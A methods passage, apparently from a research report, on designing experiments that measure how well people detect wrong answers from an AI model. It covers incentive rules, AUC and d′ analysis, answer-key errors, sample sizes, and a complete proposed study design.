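An experiment that forbids look-ups measures how well people can judge an answer using only the answer itself and their own knowledge. If look-ups are allowed, the experiment measures how well people can check the answer, which also depends on time, search skill and what is online. Both are worth measuring, but if a single group is given unclear rules about look-ups, the results can't separate the two.

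Participants may not follow instructions. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, at least one freelancer passed the work to someone else, though the rules allowed this. The freelancers recorded their screens while researching so the team could see how they worked. For a short online task, logging when people leave the page is less intrusive than recording their screens.

### Probabilities or verdicts

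A probability rating contains more information than a yes-or-no verdict. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated how many cases researchers need to compare two medical tests. Comparing tests with continuous scores took 24% to 53% fewer cases than comparing tests with a few rating categories, and yes-or-no verdicts are even coarser than those categories.

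Participants should first estimate the probability that an answer is correct, then say whether they would use it without checking. The second question is needed because one person may act on an answer they consider 60% likely to be right, while another would look it up.

### Incentives

Paying for each correct verdict works badly with an accurate model. If 95% of the answers are right, someone who accepts them all unread earns 95% of the possible bonus. A better bonus depends on the stated probability p:

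bonus = 1 − (p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who believes an answer is 70% likely to be right can expect 0.79 by saying so, but only 0.70 by claiming to be certain. Honesty is the best policy, though careful reading still earns little extra when errors are rare. A person who rates every answer at 95% gets about 95% of the maximum.

Epping and colleagues scored participants with a rule of this type, but gave prizes only to those at the top of a leaderboard, which can encourage people to gamble on extreme ratings. Paying everyone for their own score is safer. The bonus also has to be easy to connect with the task. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues told some participants about a £6 bonus that depended on whether a model imitating the participant's questioning strategy became more accurate. Knowing about the bonus had no significant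 effect.

Payments to participants can also reflect how much harm different mistakes do. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* suggests that non-experts in a simulated medical task may have treated missed illnesses and false alarms as equally serious, which doctors wouldn't. Experimenters who want to know how people behave when an error is dangerous should make accepting a wrong answer cost participants more money than rejecting a right one.

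Participants should get feedback only at the end of the session. Feedback during the session lets them learn the error rate, and Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial made the shift in criterion larger.

### Lay people or experts

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and many gave participants tasks unrelated to their expertise. Results from such groups are weak evidence about lawyers reading contracts. An experiment on expertise should have specialists and lay people judge the same answers, and should measure what each person knows with a short quiz.

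### Mistakes in the answer key

A few mistakes in the answer key matter much more when a model is nearly always right than when it is often wrong. Suppose the key is wrong for 1% of questions. Among 1,000 answers from a model that is 95% accurate, about 10 right answers are marked wrong, along with the 50 real errors, so about one in six of the answers marked wrong is correct. For a model that is 55% accurate, it is about one in eighty.

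These false errors pull every AUC towards 0.5. If one in six recorded errors were false, a model's true AUC of 0.75 would appear as about 0.71 and a reader's true AUC of 0.60 as about 0.58, so the gap between them would shrink from 0.15 to about 0.13.

Specialists should check every answer marked wrong, because the answer key may contain errors. For their trivia questions, Steyvers and colleagues had both people and a model judge whether the 336 answers matched the key, and the two agreed on 97% of them. This agreement doesn't show that the key was correct.

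The rare-target problem can also affect the checkers. If the key has only a few mistakes, they may stop expecting any. A majority vote won't necessarily help, because if each of three checkers independently misses 51% of the mistakes, the majority will miss about 52%. Checkers should see equal numbers of answers that the key marks right and wrong, with the marks hidden.

### Showing only wrong answers, or reporting only agreement

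Suppose researchers test two aids and find that each lowers acceptance of wrong answers from 70% to 50%. If participants see only wrong answers, the aids look equally good. The table adds invented figures for right answers and shows overall agreement for a set in which half the answers are wrong.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Overall agreement | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
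| No aid | 70% | 85% | 78% | 0.51 |
| First aid | 50% | 85% | 68% | 1.04 |
| Second aid | 50% | 70% | 60% | 0.52 |

The first of the two aids doubles people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, while the second only makes them more likely to reject any answer, right or wrong. Reporting only overall agreement would also mislead, because the second aid lowers agreement more and could therefore seem to protect better against blind trust.

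Studies often don't measure both mistakes people can make with AI advice: following it when it is wrong and rejecting it when it is right. Raees and Papangelis excluded several studies because they reported only measures such as accuracy, agreement or how often people switched to the AI's answer. Even among the studies they kept, 13 measured the first mistake but only eight measured the second.

Multiplying the rate at which people rely on answers by the model's error rate doesn't measure error detection. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on 65% of confidently worded responses, and multiplied such rates by how often each model was confidently wrong. The result is a useful estimate of risk, but it assumes that people can't detect errors and so rely on wrong answers as often as on equally confident right ones.

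Even full acceptance rates don't show how people reached their verdicts. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that outcomes can't distinguish reasoned reliance from blind compliance. Reading times, page visits and written reasons can help tell the two apart.

### How precise is one person's AUC?

The uncertainty in an AUC depends on the number of right answers and the number of wrong ones, not just the total. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* explains that each group is a separate source of error, so a large number of right answers can't make up for a shortage of wrong ones.

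Hanley and McNeil's formula estimates the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of lung disease, gives it in full. For R right answers, W wrong answers and a true AUC of A,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (R − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (W − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (R × W),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) is the chance that two random right answers both get higher confidence than one random wrong answer, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) is the chance that one right answer gets higher confidence than two wrong ones.

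For an AUC of 0.6, Q₁ is 0.429 and Q₂ is 0.45. With 20 right and 20 wrong answers, the numerator is 3.25 and the denominator is 400, so the standard error is √0.0081, or 0.09. One person's measured AUC could easily fall between 0.42 and 0.78.

If a model that is 95% accurate supplies 40 unselected answers, only two will be wrong on average. The standard error is then √(2.87/76), or 0.19, and the range runs from 0.22 to 0.98. The next table shows how many people are needed to reduce the standard error of the group's average to 0.01, if everyone has the same true AUC and sees a different random set of answers.

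| Right and wrong answers per person | Standard error for one person | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 0.09 | About 80 |
| 30 and 10 | 0.10 | About 100 |
| 36 and 4 | 0.14 | About 200 |
| 38 and 2 | 0.19 | About 380 |

Cutting the share of wrong answers from a half to a quarter reduces precision only slightly, but cutting it to one in twenty requires almost five times as many people to keep the same precision.

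### Raise the error rate or recruit more people?

To see how people respond to enough of a recent model's errors, researchers can include more errors in the set of answers or recruit more participants. Including more errors is cheaper but changes how accurate people expect the model to be. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people depend more on automated systems as reliability rises, though less than the improvement warrants. Acceptance rates measured with a 75%-accurate set of answers therefore won't carry over to a 95%-accurate model.

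A high error rate may train participants to look for errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

Recruiting more people keeps the task realistic and is affordable when the model is 95% accurate. At the $8 per session that Steyvers and colleagues paid for multiple-choice questions, 380 people would cost about $3,000, compared with $640 for 80. But each person must get a fixed number of wrong answers. If each participant gets 40 answers at random, about 13% will see no errors, so no AUC can be calculated for them. At 99% accuracy, two thirds would see no errors, so adding errors is the only practical way to calculate an AUC for each person.

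The best design has one group that sees many errors and another that sees the model's usual number. The first group gives a precise estimate of AUC, and the second shows whether that AUC holds when errors are rare.

### Analysing the ratings

Researchers should calculate AUC for each person and then average the results. Suppose one participant rates every right answer 60% and every wrong one 50%, while another uses 95% and 85%. Each has an AUC of 1. If researchers pool the ratings, the first person's right answers rank below the second person's wrong ones, and the AUC falls to 0.75.

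Calibration error is unreliable when computed separately for each person, because forty ratings spread over ten confidence bands leave only four per band. Even if someone's 70% ratings are perfectly calibrated, the share correct among four such answers will differ from 70% by about 19 points on average. Steyvers and colleagues therefore pooled ratings across people to compute calibration error. But pooling can hide miscalibration, because one person's overconfidence can cancel another's underconfidence.

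For accept-or-reject verdicts, researchers should report d′ and the criterion together. Both measures are very crude when a person sees only two wrong answers. Suppose someone accepts 36 of 38 right answers. With the usual correction for rates of 0% and 100%, their d′ is 0.95 if they accept both wrong answers, 1.62 if they accept one and 2.29 if they accept neither.

A *mixed model* avoids calculating a separate d′ for each person. It analyses all the verdicts together while allowing people and answers to differ:

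z(chance of accepting) = b + d·x + person's leniency + (person's extra ability)·x + answer's persuasiveness,

where x is ½ for a right answer and −½ for a wrong one. For an average person and answer, d is d′ and b is the criterion with its sign reversed. The other terms are *random effects*, meaning that the model treats these people and answers as samples from larger populations.

Leaving out the random effect for answers can make a result look far more certain than it is. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, ratings varied much more between questions (standard deviation 0.85) than between people (0.29). A finding based on hundreds of people and a dozen questions may reflect those questions more than it reflects people. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* instead included a random effect for questions but none for its 24 participants.

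Mixed models can also fail when there is too little data to estimate all their terms. Some of the models that Recchia and colleagues planned for their first experiment gave no reliable solution, so the researchers also reported simpler ones. Researchers should choose fallback models before they see the results.

### A complete design for a 2026 model

The following design would measure the discrimination gap for a model that is about 95% accurate. It starts with 8,000 short-answer questions, 2,000 each from medicine, law, science and history. The model answers each question with its usual explanation, and the researchers save its responses.

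Experimenters choose the measure of model confidence in advance. For a reasoning model, a good choice is to average the model's stated confidence with the agreement between its repeated answers, which worked well in the tests by Del and colleagues.

About 400 answers should be wrong, but with a 1% error rate in the answer key, about 480 will be marked wrong. Two specialists check these 480, mixed with another 480 that were marked right. The researchers then draw 300 wrong answers and 900 right ones at random, regardless of the model's confidence.

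| Group | People | Right and wrong answers each | Look-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main group | 240 lay adults | 30 and 10 | No |
| Rare errors | 400 lay adults | 38 and 2 | No |
| Web access | 100 lay adults | 30 and 10 | Yes, with page visits logged |
| Medical answers only | 60 doctors and 60 lay adults | 30 and 10 | No |

Each person sees a different random selection and knows the true share of wrong answers. A random half of each group answers every question before seeing the model's answer. Everyone rates the probability that the model is right and says whether they would use the answer without checking. Each person earns up to $4 under the quadratic rule for one rating picked at random. The people judging medical answers also take a 20-question quiz beforehand. Nobody gets feedback until the end. At $12 an hour for 45 minutes, the 800 lay participants would cost about $7,200 before bonuses.

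The discrimination gap is the model's AUC on the 1,200 answers minus the average AUC of the main group. If the true values are 0.75 and 0.60, the formula gives standard errors of 0.015 for the model and 0.018 for the effect of the choice of answers on people's average. Random differences between the 240 participants add about 0.007, assuming that their true AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.05. If these errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of

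√(0.015² + 0.018² + 0.007²) ≈ 0.024,

or a margin of about five points of AUC (0.05) either way. A gap of 0.15 would be unmistakable, and one half that size would still be clearly above zero. Doubling the number of participants would hardly improve this, while doubling the number of answers would reduce the standard error to about 0.018.

*Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that the formula assumes independent observations and can understate uncertainty when the observations are clustered. The final analysis should therefore use a *bootstrap*, which repeats the calculation on thousands of random resamples of both the people and the answers.

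The calibration gap and the criterion should be measured in the rare-error group, because the share of correct answers it sees matches the model's real accuracy. Comparing the two groups' average AUC would reliably detect a difference of about 0.035. If AUC is lower when errors are rare, the main group's result understates the discrimination gap in ordinary use.
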